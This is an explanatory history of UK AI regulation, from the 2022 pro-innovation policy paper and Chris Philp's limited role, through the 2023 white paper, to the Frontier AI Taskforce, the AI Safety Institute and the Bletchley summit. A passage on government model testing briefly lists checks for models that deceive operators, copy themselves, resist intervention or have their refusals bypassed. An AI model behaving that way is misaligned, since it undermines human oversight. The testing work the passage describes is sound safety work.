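# UK AI regulation from Chris Philp's pro-innovation framework to frontier safety

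## The 2022 policy paper and Chris Philp's part in it

The United Kingdom regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medicines. On 18 July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) set out the government's plan for this arrangement in a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, and invited comments. The paper contained no draft law. Ministers proposed six general principles, asked each regulator to work out what they meant in its own field, and encouraged regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures before binding rules. In her foreword, the Secretary of State, Nadine Dorries, called for "light-touch" regulation. The principles were government policy with no Act of Parliament behind them, so nobody could penalise a company or a regulator for ignoring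 them.

Later UK policy grew out of the 2022 policy paper. In March 2023 the government turned the paper's proposal into a framework in a white paper, a formal statement of policy that may precede a law. Later measures, including the separate Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, had to fit alongside a system of existing regulators and voluntary principles. The 2022 paper also set out how the UK meant to differ from the European Union, which was then drafting a binding AI Act.

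Chris Philp, a Conservative MP, was minister for tech and the digital economy while officials prepared the paper. He took the post on 16 September 2021 and resigned on 7 July 2022, as Boris Johnson's government collapsed. The paper, signed by Dorries, came out eleven days later. Philp's successor, Damian Collins, promoted it in the government's press release, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*.

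### Philp's record on AI

The public record of Philp's views on AI regulation is thin, consisting mostly of passages in three speeches, some evidence to a House of Lords committee, a foreword and a press statement. AI was also a small part of his job. When he appeared before the committee in November 2021, its chair described a brief that ran from online safety to gambling and lotteries, and much of the session was about the Online Safety Bill.

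Philp made his clearest statement on regulation in his first week as minister, when he launched the government's ten-year AI strategy on 22 September 2021. In *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*, Philp (2021) promised to "keep regulatory intervention to a minimum". He said the government would generally use existing structures, approach the subject with a "permissive mindset", and avoid public harm where there was evidence of it. techUK (2021), the technology industry's trade association, highlighted the line about minimal intervention in its summary of the launch.

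Those few sentences already contain much of the 2022 policy paper, but the dates suggest that the policy did not originate with Philp. He told the same audience that he had become minister only the week before. The strategy he was launching, DCMS's *National AI Strategy* (2021), carried a foreword by Dorries and the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, and traced the sector-by-sector policy back to 2018. That year, the government had agreed with the House of Lords that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate for the time being. The strategy also listed the main options for the future: removing burdens on business, keeping the sector-based approach, or adding principles that cut across sectors. The 2022 policy paper combined the last two.

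Philp's public contribution was mostly argument. According to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), he said the government would publish a "pro-innovation and light-touch" approach to AI early in 2022. He gave his reasons while discussing digital regulation in general. He argued that statute cannot anticipate every situation and that a fixed regulatory structure may go out of date. He also wanted an overwhelming case before creating any new public body, because reorganisation costs money and distracts staff who are worrying about their jobs. He thought broad principles could also give Britain a competitive advantage over "Napoleonic code jurisdictions" with more prescriptive rules, though he said he had no particular country in mind.

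Philp was more direct in Manchester on 9 March 2022. In *Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy speech at Digital City Festival*, he said that the EU had over-regulated genetically modified organisms and so driven that work to the United States. Outside the EU, he said, Britain could avoid the same mistake and take a "proportionate approach" to AI. He offered no evidence that AI companies would respond to regulation as biotechnology companies had.

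Philp also promoted two practical projects from the strategy. The first was *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit. Assurance means independently checking that an AI system does what its supplier claims. In his foreword, Philp presented assurance as a market-based complement to formal regulation. The second project was the AI Standards Hub, a scheme to get more British organisations involved in writing international technical standards. In DCMS's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence* (January 2022), he confirmed that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would lead the pilot. DCMS later cited both projects in the 2022 policy paper as ways to support regulation.

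The white paper was delayed while Philp was responsible for it. The government had promised it for early 2022 in its strategy, but on 23 March Philp told a conference in his speech *International collaboration on AI and data governance* that it would appear "later this year". In July the government published the policy paper as its "emerging thinking" and postponed the white paper to late 2022.

Philp did not define AI or list the principles in any of the three speeches. The detailed design probably owes more to officials in the Office for AI, a unit shared by DCMS and the business department, which the strategy had tasked with developing the national position. The Oxford Politics Blog likewise credits the civil service with carrying the work through the political turmoil. Dorries had formal responsibility and also made the written statement to the Commons, as the Lords text of UK Parliament's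 *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) confirms. "Philp's framework" is therefore fair shorthand for the period in which the policy took shape, but would be an overstatement as a claim about authorship.

During the events of 2023 he held the policing brief at the Home Office.

### What DCMS thought was wrong with the existing law

Parliament had passed no law specifically to regulate AI, but many older laws already applied to it. Data protection law contains rules on automated decisions. Equality law applies when an AI system discriminates, and the rules for financial services and medical research may cover AI in those fields. DCMS called the result a patchwork and found four faults in it.

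First, the law was unclear. Whether a statute applied to an AI product was often a matter of interpretation, which is hardest on small firms with no lawyers. Regulators' remits also overlapped, so several might oversee the same company's use of the same system for the same purpose, perhaps with contradictory demands. DCMS gave the example of a start-up that wanted to sell advice from a language model in several regulated markets but was holding back because of the legal uncertainty.

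Regulators' powers were also inconsistent. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine organisations that break data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine anyone for breaking equality law. An organisation could therefore face quite different sanctions depending on whether its AI system mishandled personal data or discriminated. There were also gaps, because lawmakers had not written the older laws with AI in mind. DCMS was concerned about decisions that no one could explain, weak incentives for developers to put safety first, and uncertainty over who was responsible for what. It also noted the possible effect of deepfakes on democracy.

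Little of this was new. The 2021 strategy had already warned of inconsistency, overlap and issues that fell between regulators, and had asked whether the sector-based approach was still adequate. In 2022, DCMS decided to keep that approach and try to coordinate it better.

### How the framework would work

The first step was to decide what counted as AI. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 followed the pattern of EU product safety law and included a definition. DCMS thought this definition too coarse to capture the many applications of AI and feared that it would hinder innovation. It also rejected setting no boundaries, because businesses would not know which systems the rules covered and the courts might draw the line differently in each sector.

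DCMS defined AI by two traits and left regulators to write more detailed definitions for their own fields. The first, adaptiveness, means that a system learns patterns from data instead of only following instructions written by a person. Its results can be very hard to explain, and it may repeat errors in the data. The second, autonomy, means that a system makes decisions without a human directing each step, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for them. A self-driving car has both traits because it learns from driving data and controls its own speed and direction. After a crash, investigators may struggle to establish why the car acted as it did, and a court may find it hard to decide who should pay. DCMS applied the same test to the language models of the day, for which it listed concerns about privacy and security, harmful content, and bias copied from training data.

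DCMS then proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology whose risks depend on what people do with it. The same image-recognition technique might sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and on this view only the medical use needs a medical regulator's attention. The principles could still apply to developers, or to anyone else involved in the life of an AI system, if a regulator acting within its own remit judged that their activities created a risk worth managing.

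The UK plan differed most from the EU's in refusing a "fixed, central list of risks and mitigations". The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) had noted the previous autumn that the Commission proposed strict rules for certain "high risk" types of AI, while the British government expected less regulation to encourage innovation. DCMS gave three reasons for refusing a central list. Similar applications can carry different risks in different settings, so a single list would impose needless rules on some of them. A list would also become outdated quickly, and a central approach would waste the knowledge of regulators who already understood their sectors. DCMS conceded that its approach would be less uniform, and offered the cross-sectoral principles as the remedy.

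The 2022 policy paper set out six principles for regulating AI, which the government reduced to five in 2023. They built on principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had already adopted.

- Safety: every regulator should assess how likely AI is to endanger people in its field, and keep its demands in line with those it makes of comparable products without AI.
- Security and reliability: a system should do what its makers claim in normal use, and they should test it and train it on suitable data.
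- Transparency: regulators could require information about a system's purpose, data and logic. In some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal, they might prohibit decisions that no one can explain.
- Fairness: decisions with a large effect on people's lives, such as those on credit or job applications, should be justifiable. Each regulator would define fairness for its own sector and decide where it was relevant.
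- Responsibility: an identifiable person or company must always answer for what an AI system does.
- Redress: people should be able to contest an outcome that affects them, subject to context and proportionality.

The principles are broadly worded, and DCMS said it did not intend them to create an extensive new set of rights for individuals. A rejected loan applicant, for example, could not rely on the fairness principle in court. They would depend on existing law and on whatever the financial regulator decided fairness required.

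Regulators would decide whether, when and how companies had to show that they had followed a principle, and DCMS encouraged them to consider guidance or voluntary measures first. The government referred in its press release to six principles "that regulators must apply", but said in the policy paper that they would "not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations". The policy paper is the better guide, because non-statutory principles give regulators no new powers or duties.

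For the same reason, much depended on the regulators' own powers and skills. DCMS acknowledged that some lacked the legal flexibility to put the principles into practice and some lacked the expertise. It suggested sharing specialists between regulators or borrowing them from industry and universities, but announced no money for this. It looked to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group of four regulators covering competition, data protection, communications and finance, for coordination. The Alan Turing Institute published its own study of regulators on the same day. Computer Weekly's *Pro-business AI framework spans sector-specific regulations* reported that the study, based on questionnaires to regulators, found limits to the expertise they had built up within single sectors and urged them to pool resources. That finding weakens the third of DCMS's arguments against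 a central approach, because a regulator can know its sector well without knowing how AI behaves in it.

DCMS saw no need for legislation "at this stage". It wanted to watch how the principles worked and change them quickly if necessary, which is easier when they are not in a statute. It left open the possibility of a later law to coordinate regulators, update their powers or create new institutions. However, it expected to give regulators new powers over particular applications only where nothing else would deal with a high-impact risk. The call for views closed on 26 September 2022.

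The paper included a short instruction that proved important. DCMS asked regulators to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and not to impose controls on uses of AI that posed "low or hypothetical risk". This sensibly protects small companies with harmless products from needless paperwork. But the phrase groups low risks, which someone has assessed and found to be small, with hypothetical risks, which have not yet happened but may be very large. DCMS did not say how a regulator should treat a danger that was both unproven and severe.

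Ten months before the 2022 policy paper, DCMS wrote in the 2021 strategy that it took "seriously" the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's that pursues aims its makers did not intend. It gave the Office for AI the task of coordinating work across government to assess such risks. The 2022 paper did not mention artificial general intelligence and left long-term risks to a horizon-scanning function that DCMS had yet to design.

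## How the March 2023 white paper was meant to work

Michelle Donelan, Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the delayed white paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Her new department had taken over AI policy from DCMS the month before. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) kept most of the 2022 design, including DCMS's two-part definition of AI. Existing regulators would still apply non-statutory principles, and ministers ruled out a new AI regulator.

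The white paper added several "central functions" for central government, such as keeping a register of AI risks and checking whether regulators were acting coherently. Ministers also expected to ask Parliament later to place a legal duty on regulators to take the principles into account.

### What the call for views changed

Both additions came out of the 2022 call for views. In *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*, a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Donelan (2023) described the call as "speaking to over 130 organisations". According to the white paper, however, the more than 130 respondents included individuals as well as organisations, and officials met only 39 stakeholders.

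Most respondents liked leaving regulation to existing regulators, but businesses complained of expensive confusion when no regulator was clearly responsible for an issue. Respondents disagreed about who should coordinate the regulators. Some wanted a bigger role for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, some a new central body, and others a single lead regulator. The UK Government decided to coordinate them itself for the time being. Other respondents objected that nobody could enforce a non-statutory principle, and some regulators feared that they lacked the legal basis even to consider the principles. The government proposed the duty in response to these concerns.

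Ministers turned down several other requests. They did not name human rights or environmental sustainability among the principles, saying regulators would follow existing law anyway. When respondents asked for a central description of "unacceptable risk", ministers promised central risk monitoring instead. Many respondents also warned that companies trading across borders would follow the strictest rules they faced. If they were right, light British rules would do little for a company that also sold in the EU. The government replied that it would work for compatible rules through bodies such as the OECD and the G7.

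The call for views closed in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ministers gathered most of this evidence before the public had much experience of large language models. In her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, Donelan (2023) mentioned the sudden rise in public awareness of generative AI and gave the speed of change as a reason to start without legislation.

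Ministers also dropped DCMS's request that regulators leave "low or hypothetical" risks alone. They instead gave the central risk function the job of monitoring "high impact but low probability" risks, listing existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example. They did not settle what anyone would do if such a risk were found.

### From six principles to five

The government merged the 2022 principle on safety with the one on security and reliability because they overlapped. It kept the other four but renamed and rewrote them, in some places quite substantially.

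- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their lives, and the people responsible for them should keep reassessing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and why an organisation is using AI, and to get an explanation suited to the risk. The government dropped its earlier suggestion that regulators might ban unexplainable decisions in settings such as tribunals.
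- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Regulators would still describe fairness for their own sectors, but the government now tied it to particular laws, including the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee their AI systems properly, with clear lines of accountability from design to use.
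- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest a harmful decision or outcome. The government added that its non-statutory approach would create no new rights or routes to redress.

Rewriting the accountability principle had the largest consequences. In 2022, DCMS had written that legal liability "must always rest" with an identifiable person or company. The 2023 version dropped this rule. Elsewhere in the white paper, the government wrote that it was "too soon to make decisions about liability" and left existing law unchanged.

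### From principles to guidance to a possible law

The UK government planned to introduce the framework in stages. Within six months, it would issue the principles to regulators with initial guidance on using them, reply to the consultation (the reply came in February 2024), and publish a roadmap for the central functions. Regulators would then explain to companies in their sectors how the principles fitted with existing law and how to comply. Where several regulators had an interest in the same use of AI, the government hoped they would write joint guidance.

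*UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, the UK Government's press release for the launch, said regulators "will issue practical guidance" over the next 12 months. But in the white paper, the government committed only to "encourage key regulators" to publish guidance within that time, and planned further help for any that had not. It could not promise more because the principles did not bind the regulators.

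The central functions were meant to coordinate the regulators' work. A government team would monitor whether the principles were working, help regulators interpret them consistently, and watch for new developments. It would also maintain the risk register and identify risks that no regulator covered. Other tasks included educating businesses and the public, keeping British rules compatible with foreign ones, and running a £2 million sandbox, a scheme to help companies get new products through the rules. Ministers accepted that an independent body might eventually do this work better, but until then the government would be judging the success of its own policy.

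Monitoring was also supposed to determine whether a law was necessary, starting with a first evaluation report at least 12 months after the white paper. If the report showed that regulators were applying the principles well, ministers would not impose a statutory duty on them. Otherwise, ministers expected to introduce one "when parliamentary time allows", without committing to a date.

The proposed duty was to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had taken account of each one, but could still decide that its sector needed no action. The public sector equality duty in British law uses the same formula, requiring public bodies to consider equality without dictating what they decide. The proposed duty would have dealt with the complaint that some regulators had no legal basis for considering the principles, and would have made the principles harder to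 ignore. It would not have placed any obligation on companies, given the Equality and Human Rights Commission the power to fine, or extended any regulator's remit to a new part of the economy.

The UK Government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* set out four options, from weakest to strongest: doing nothing, advisory principles alone, a duty supported by central functions, and a central AI regulator with new legal requirements. At its launch, the framework fell between the second and third options, with central functions planned but no duty.

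### Models with many uses

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a vast quantity of data and can serve many purposes. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. The UK Government treated foundation models as within the framework because they are adaptive and autonomous, but it recognised that they fitted badly, writing that they were unlikely to be "directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator".

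The white paper's decision to regulate uses makes general-purpose models difficult to cover. A medical regulator has authority over a product because of its medical purpose. A general-purpose language model has no particular purpose until somebody builds a product with it, and by then the model's developer may be several contracts away from the patient. Yet there are some faults that only the developer can correct. If a model tends to invent plausible falsehoods, every product built on it may inherit the tendency, and each regulator will see only the cases in its own field.

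Ministers thought that too much liability for businesses that merely use a model might discourage them from adopting AI, while too much for the developer, who cannot foresee every use, might hold back innovation. They decided that specific rules for foundation models would be "premature" and made language models a core focus of central monitoring instead. They also consulted on a legal requirement to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is easier to measure than data or talent. They warned that this measure would be a less useful guide to who held powerful models if development became more open-source.

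### A start-up that sells advice

In 2022, DCMS imagined a start-up that wanted to use a language model to sell legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The example shows how the parts of the white paper's framework were supposed to work together.

Some rules apply to all three products. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law over the personal details that customers type in. The Equality Act applies if the system treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or disability. Consumer law may help a customer who has paid for the service, although the UK Government admitted it was unclear how well the law would protect people who bought AI-based services.

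The other rules depend on the type of advice:

- Financial: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has the firmest grip. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a company needs authorisation to give regulated financial advice, and the FCA can punish it for breaking the rules. A customer with a complaint can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge.
- Medical: if the product is meant to diagnose illness or guide treatment, it may count as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would then apply product safety law, and it had already published a roadmap for AI in such devices.
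- Legal: the white paper named no regulator for legal services. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority oversees solicitors and their firms, but the law reserves only certain work to authorised lawyers, such as conducting litigation. A company can give much ordinary legal advice without any such authorisation.

The principles would leave these powers unchanged and give the regulators a common list of subjects for guidance. From that guidance, the company might learn how to test its system, when to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, which decisions to document, and how to handle complaints. The government gave a similar example of an imaginary insurer, for which it hoped the FCA, the Information Commissioner and the equality commission would write joint guidance. Such guidance would help a small firm without lawyers. However, it would depend on each regulator choosing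 to write it, and it is not obvious which regulator would do so for general legal advice.

Suppose the underlying model misstates a pension rule and a customer loses money by following the advice. The FCA and the ombudsman would hold the start-up responsible because it is the authorised firm. The model's developer has sold no financial advice and would normally be outside the FCA's remit. The start-up could try to recover its losses from the developer, but that would depend on their contract, and a small company is unlikely to have negotiated the terms. It would also have to keep using a model it could not fix. If the same model made a similar mistake about tenancy law, a customer who had bought the advice from an unauthorised company might have to sue for compensation.

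The start-up is an identifiable company, so even the stricter 2022 liability rule would have held it liable. The framework provided no way to shift responsibility to the developer when the developer was at fault. The government said it would consider intervening if existing law proved unfair or ineffective.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published the fullest early assessment of the plan, *Regulating AI in the UK*, in July 2023. The Institute welcomed the central functions but doubted that the framework would cover the whole economy, that regulators had the means to apply it, and that it would arrive in time.

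On coverage, it pointed out that much of the economy has no regulator with overall responsibility. No one comprehensively monitors recruitment, for instance, and government departments administer benefits and look for tax fraud largely without a dedicated regulator. It was unclear who would apply the principles in these areas.

The Institute commissioned the law firm AWO to examine three imaginary cases: software that assigns shifts to workers, a mortgage check that analyses applicants' biometric data, and a foundation-model chatbot that advises benefits claimants. AWO assumed that the white paper was in force and that Parliament had passed a pending bill to loosen data protection law. It reached the following judgements.

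| Question | Shift software | Mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law set requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

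The mortgage applicant is the best protected of the three, mainly because of the FCA and the free ombudsman. This supports the government's view that a strong sector regulator can deal with AI, and also shows how much protection depends on having one. But even that applicant would struggle to find out that the system had treated them wrongly, and people rarely complain about a harm they cannot see. The three cases show that protection varied with the sector, even where the person had a lot at stake, but because they are invented, they cannot show how common such harms are.

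The Ada Lovelace Institute was equally doubtful about regulators' capacity. AWO concluded that the Information Commissioner and the equality commission lacked the powers, resources and information to protect people reliably, and had not always used the powers they had. The Institute noted that regulators in fields such as civil nuclear power and aviation receive tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and argued that AI regulation would need funding on a similar scale. The government again suggested in the white paper that regulators share experts, but announced no new budget for them.

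The Institute supported a statutory duty but thought that a duty only to "have regard" to the principles would be too easy to satisfy, since a regulator could simply say it had considered them. It wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set measures. It also called for powers over developers before their products reached the market and compulsory reporting by the makers of foundation models. It wanted clearer law on liability too, warning that larger companies could otherwise use contracts to pass legal and financial risk down to smaller ones, such as the start-up in the government's example.

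### The case for flexibility

As in 2022, the government defended its approach by arguing that detailed rules would soon be out of date. It also argued that the cost of complying would fall hardest on small firms, which made up almost 90% of businesses in the AI sector. Regulators had told officials that refusing to use AI carried risks too, for example in healthcare. Ministers argued that Parliament could legislate if a serious gap appeared. Donelan presented the framework as a middle course between rigid rules and no intervention, with the government "testing and learning" as it went.

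Some economic evidence also supported the plan. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, written for the government, estimated that adapting sector regulation would reduce UK AI revenue by less than creating a central regulator. This favours adapting sector regulation if the two approaches protect people equally well, but a revenue forecast cannot show that they do. Companies including DeepMind and Microsoft also endorsed the plan in the government's press release, though both had an obvious interest in lighter rules. The public may have wanted firmer rules. In a national survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 62% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

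These arguments are strongest against a long AI statute or a single new regulator. They are weaker against most of the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals, which would have left existing regulators in charge. Extra funding for a regulator does not become obsolete when the technology changes, and requiring developers to report what they were building would have given the government better information for its own monitoring.

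The plan to test and learn was weakest in how it gathered information. Ministers could adjust the framework only if they heard about its failures, and AWO had found that both regulators and the people affected would often miss them. The central team meant to collect evidence of these failures would not be fully working for at least a year. The Institute thought this was too slow and suggested that the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government was then setting up, should immediately start a public record of AI failures and harms.

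## The Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit

The Foundation Model Taskforce began mainly as a way to bring AI into British businesses and public services. Ministers announced it in March 2023 and committed £100 million to it on 24 April, less than four weeks after the white paper. According to the government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would spend the money on foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capabilities and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple productivity growth. They also mentioned safety, largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

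By November, the Taskforce had become a state institute that tested the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities.

### How the Taskforce's purpose changed

Chloe Smith stood in as Secretary of State from 28 April to 20 July 2023 while Michelle Donelan was on maternity leave. On 24 May, Smith and the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The three chief executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce.

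On 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the same companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He also said the Taskforce's £100 million was more than any other government was dedicating to AI safety, though in April ministers had presented the same money as a budget for infrastructure and procurement. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had agreed to share.

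The government named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce on 18 June. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Safety research was now a "key focus" for the months before an international summit, which Sunak had announced on a trip to the United States in early June.

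On 7 September, the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name that reflected its work on the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twelve days later, in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers told Parliament that they would delay their response to the white paper consultation so that it could take account of the summit. They also confirmed that they had set up the central team for monitoring AI risks that the white paper had promised.

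In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that the only organisations testing the safety of AI were those developing it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He wanted the government to learn to test the models itself, and announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do so. He refused to "rush to regulate", asking how Parliament could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood.

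### Why the government changed course

The government itself attributed its shift towards frontier safety to the technology. In her foreword to AISI's founding paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". On 8 November, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave MPs a more detailed account, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said that more investment generally produced more capable models, but that even their creators could not predict which abilities would appear.

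GPT-4's release alone does not explain the timing. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, about two weeks before ministers described specific rules for foundation models as premature and about six weeks before they announced the Taskforce's procurement budget. The release may have made people worry about GPT-4's successors, but it did not immediately change policy.

Expert warnings fit the dates somewhat better. In June, Sunak said that the pioneers of AI were warning of extreme risks. In October, he quoted a statement by hundreds of experts that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He added that the danger was uncertain and that some experts thought it would never happen. The experts' statement appeared on 30 May, six days after Sunak had discussed existential threats with the companies, so it can only have reinforced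 a change already under way. Prominent researchers had, however, been giving similar warnings since the spring.

Sunak told his June audience that he hoped to make Britain the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he was presenting the country as a possible base for a global regulator. Clifford admitted that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy with a summit that did little more than put AI safety on the international agenda. The United States published its most detailed AI policy on the eve of the summit. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* suggested on this basis that the event had pushed Washington into action, though the timing alone does not prove it.

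Diplomatic ambition is a good explanation for the summit and how quickly Britain organised it, but a weaker one for the hiring of scientists to test models, which was slow work done mostly out of public view. Most likely, warnings about future models persuaded ministers to take frontier risks seriously, and Sunak saw an opening for Britain to lead. However, most of the evidence comes from ministers and their appointees, who had good reason to emphasise danger over prestige.

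### How the government tested models

The government had almost no frontier AI expertise, so the Taskforce first had to recruit researchers. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that when Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. This had risen to 150 years by the end of October, according to the summary of a second report by Hogarth (2023), though years of experience are a crude measure of ability.

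The Taskforce also brought in outside specialists. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on cyberattacks, and the Collective Intelligence Project helped design tests of models' effects on society. The Taskforce's advisory board included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ as well as AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

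The government next had to obtain the models, for which it depended on the developers. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that testers should at least be able to use a model in every form the public would get. If a company planned to offer only a chatbot, testers could test the chatbot. If it planned to let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, testers needed to do that too, because a criminal might use fine-tuning to make it more dangerous. For a model that anyone could download, they needed the full model. Clifford also said the agreements provided for "logging-free access", so that companies would not train later models on the testers' questions. Without it, a government expert asking about a biological weapon might give away sensitive knowledge.

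The tests themselves fell into four areas, which the government set out in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

- Misuse: whether a model would make it easier for someone to carry out a cyberattack, acquire a weapon or run a large disinformation campaign.
- Effects on society: biased outputs, invasions of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy. Testers might study some of these after release, using reports of real incidents.
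- Safeguards: whether an attacker could get round a model's refusals or steal the model.
- Loss of control: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

If testers found a potentially dangerous ability, they would discuss possible safeguards with the developer and inform the government's risk and regulatory teams. The government had good reason to do such tests itself, because outsiders could not verify a company's own results and companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst national security threats. Clifford added a commercial reason. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and he expected competition to make such a delay much harder next time.

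But AISI had no legal power to demand a model, see a developer's internal results, order a fix or delay a release. The government wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Nor would AISI certify any system as safe, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. Sunak had added an outside check on the companies' own testing, but the companies still decided what to share and whether to fix any problems.

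### What the summit produced

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and said that its developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They promised to work together to understand the risks, but accepted that each country might regulate differently. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, in much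 the same language as the white paper.

Getting China and the United States to sign the same description of the risks was a diplomatic achievement. But the Declaration created no enforceable obligations, and Clifford said it had to be "relatively high-level".

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one) discussed testing. They agreed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) that new models should undergo rigorous assessment before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in external tests. The wording is cautious. Governments "plan" to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and no company promises to submit a particular model or to wait for the results. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is firmer, stating that the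 companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

China took no part in that agreement. Clifford denied that there had been a dispute and said the organisers had always planned the session for countries with shared values and long-standing security cooperation. He also said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers in the West and Western companies did not serve customers in China. This was a practical reason for leaving China out, but it meant the agreement covered only part of frontier AI development.

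Another lasting product of the summit was AISI, which took over the Taskforce's researchers and kept Hogarth as chair. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Taskforce's work on using AI in public services and building up British capability stayed with the department. The original £100 million was meant to fund all of this work, so it is a poor measure of Britain's spending on safety alone.

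Britain also commissioned Bengio to chair an international scientific report on frontier AI, with advisers from the participating countries. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) said the report would summarise existing research without recommending policies. Sunak had taken the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

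Some participants wanted to go much further. Several said governments would eventually have to put the voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that, above certain capability levels, governments should presume a model was dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

### The complaint about present harms

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), objected to the summit before it began. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) contains extracts from their open letter to Sunak. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that concentrated on remote risks while the companies creating those risks helped to shape the rules. They wrote that AI was already hurting people through dismissals by algorithm, unfair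 profiling of loan applicants and discredited forms of predictive policing. They wanted the affected workers and communities to have an equal say.

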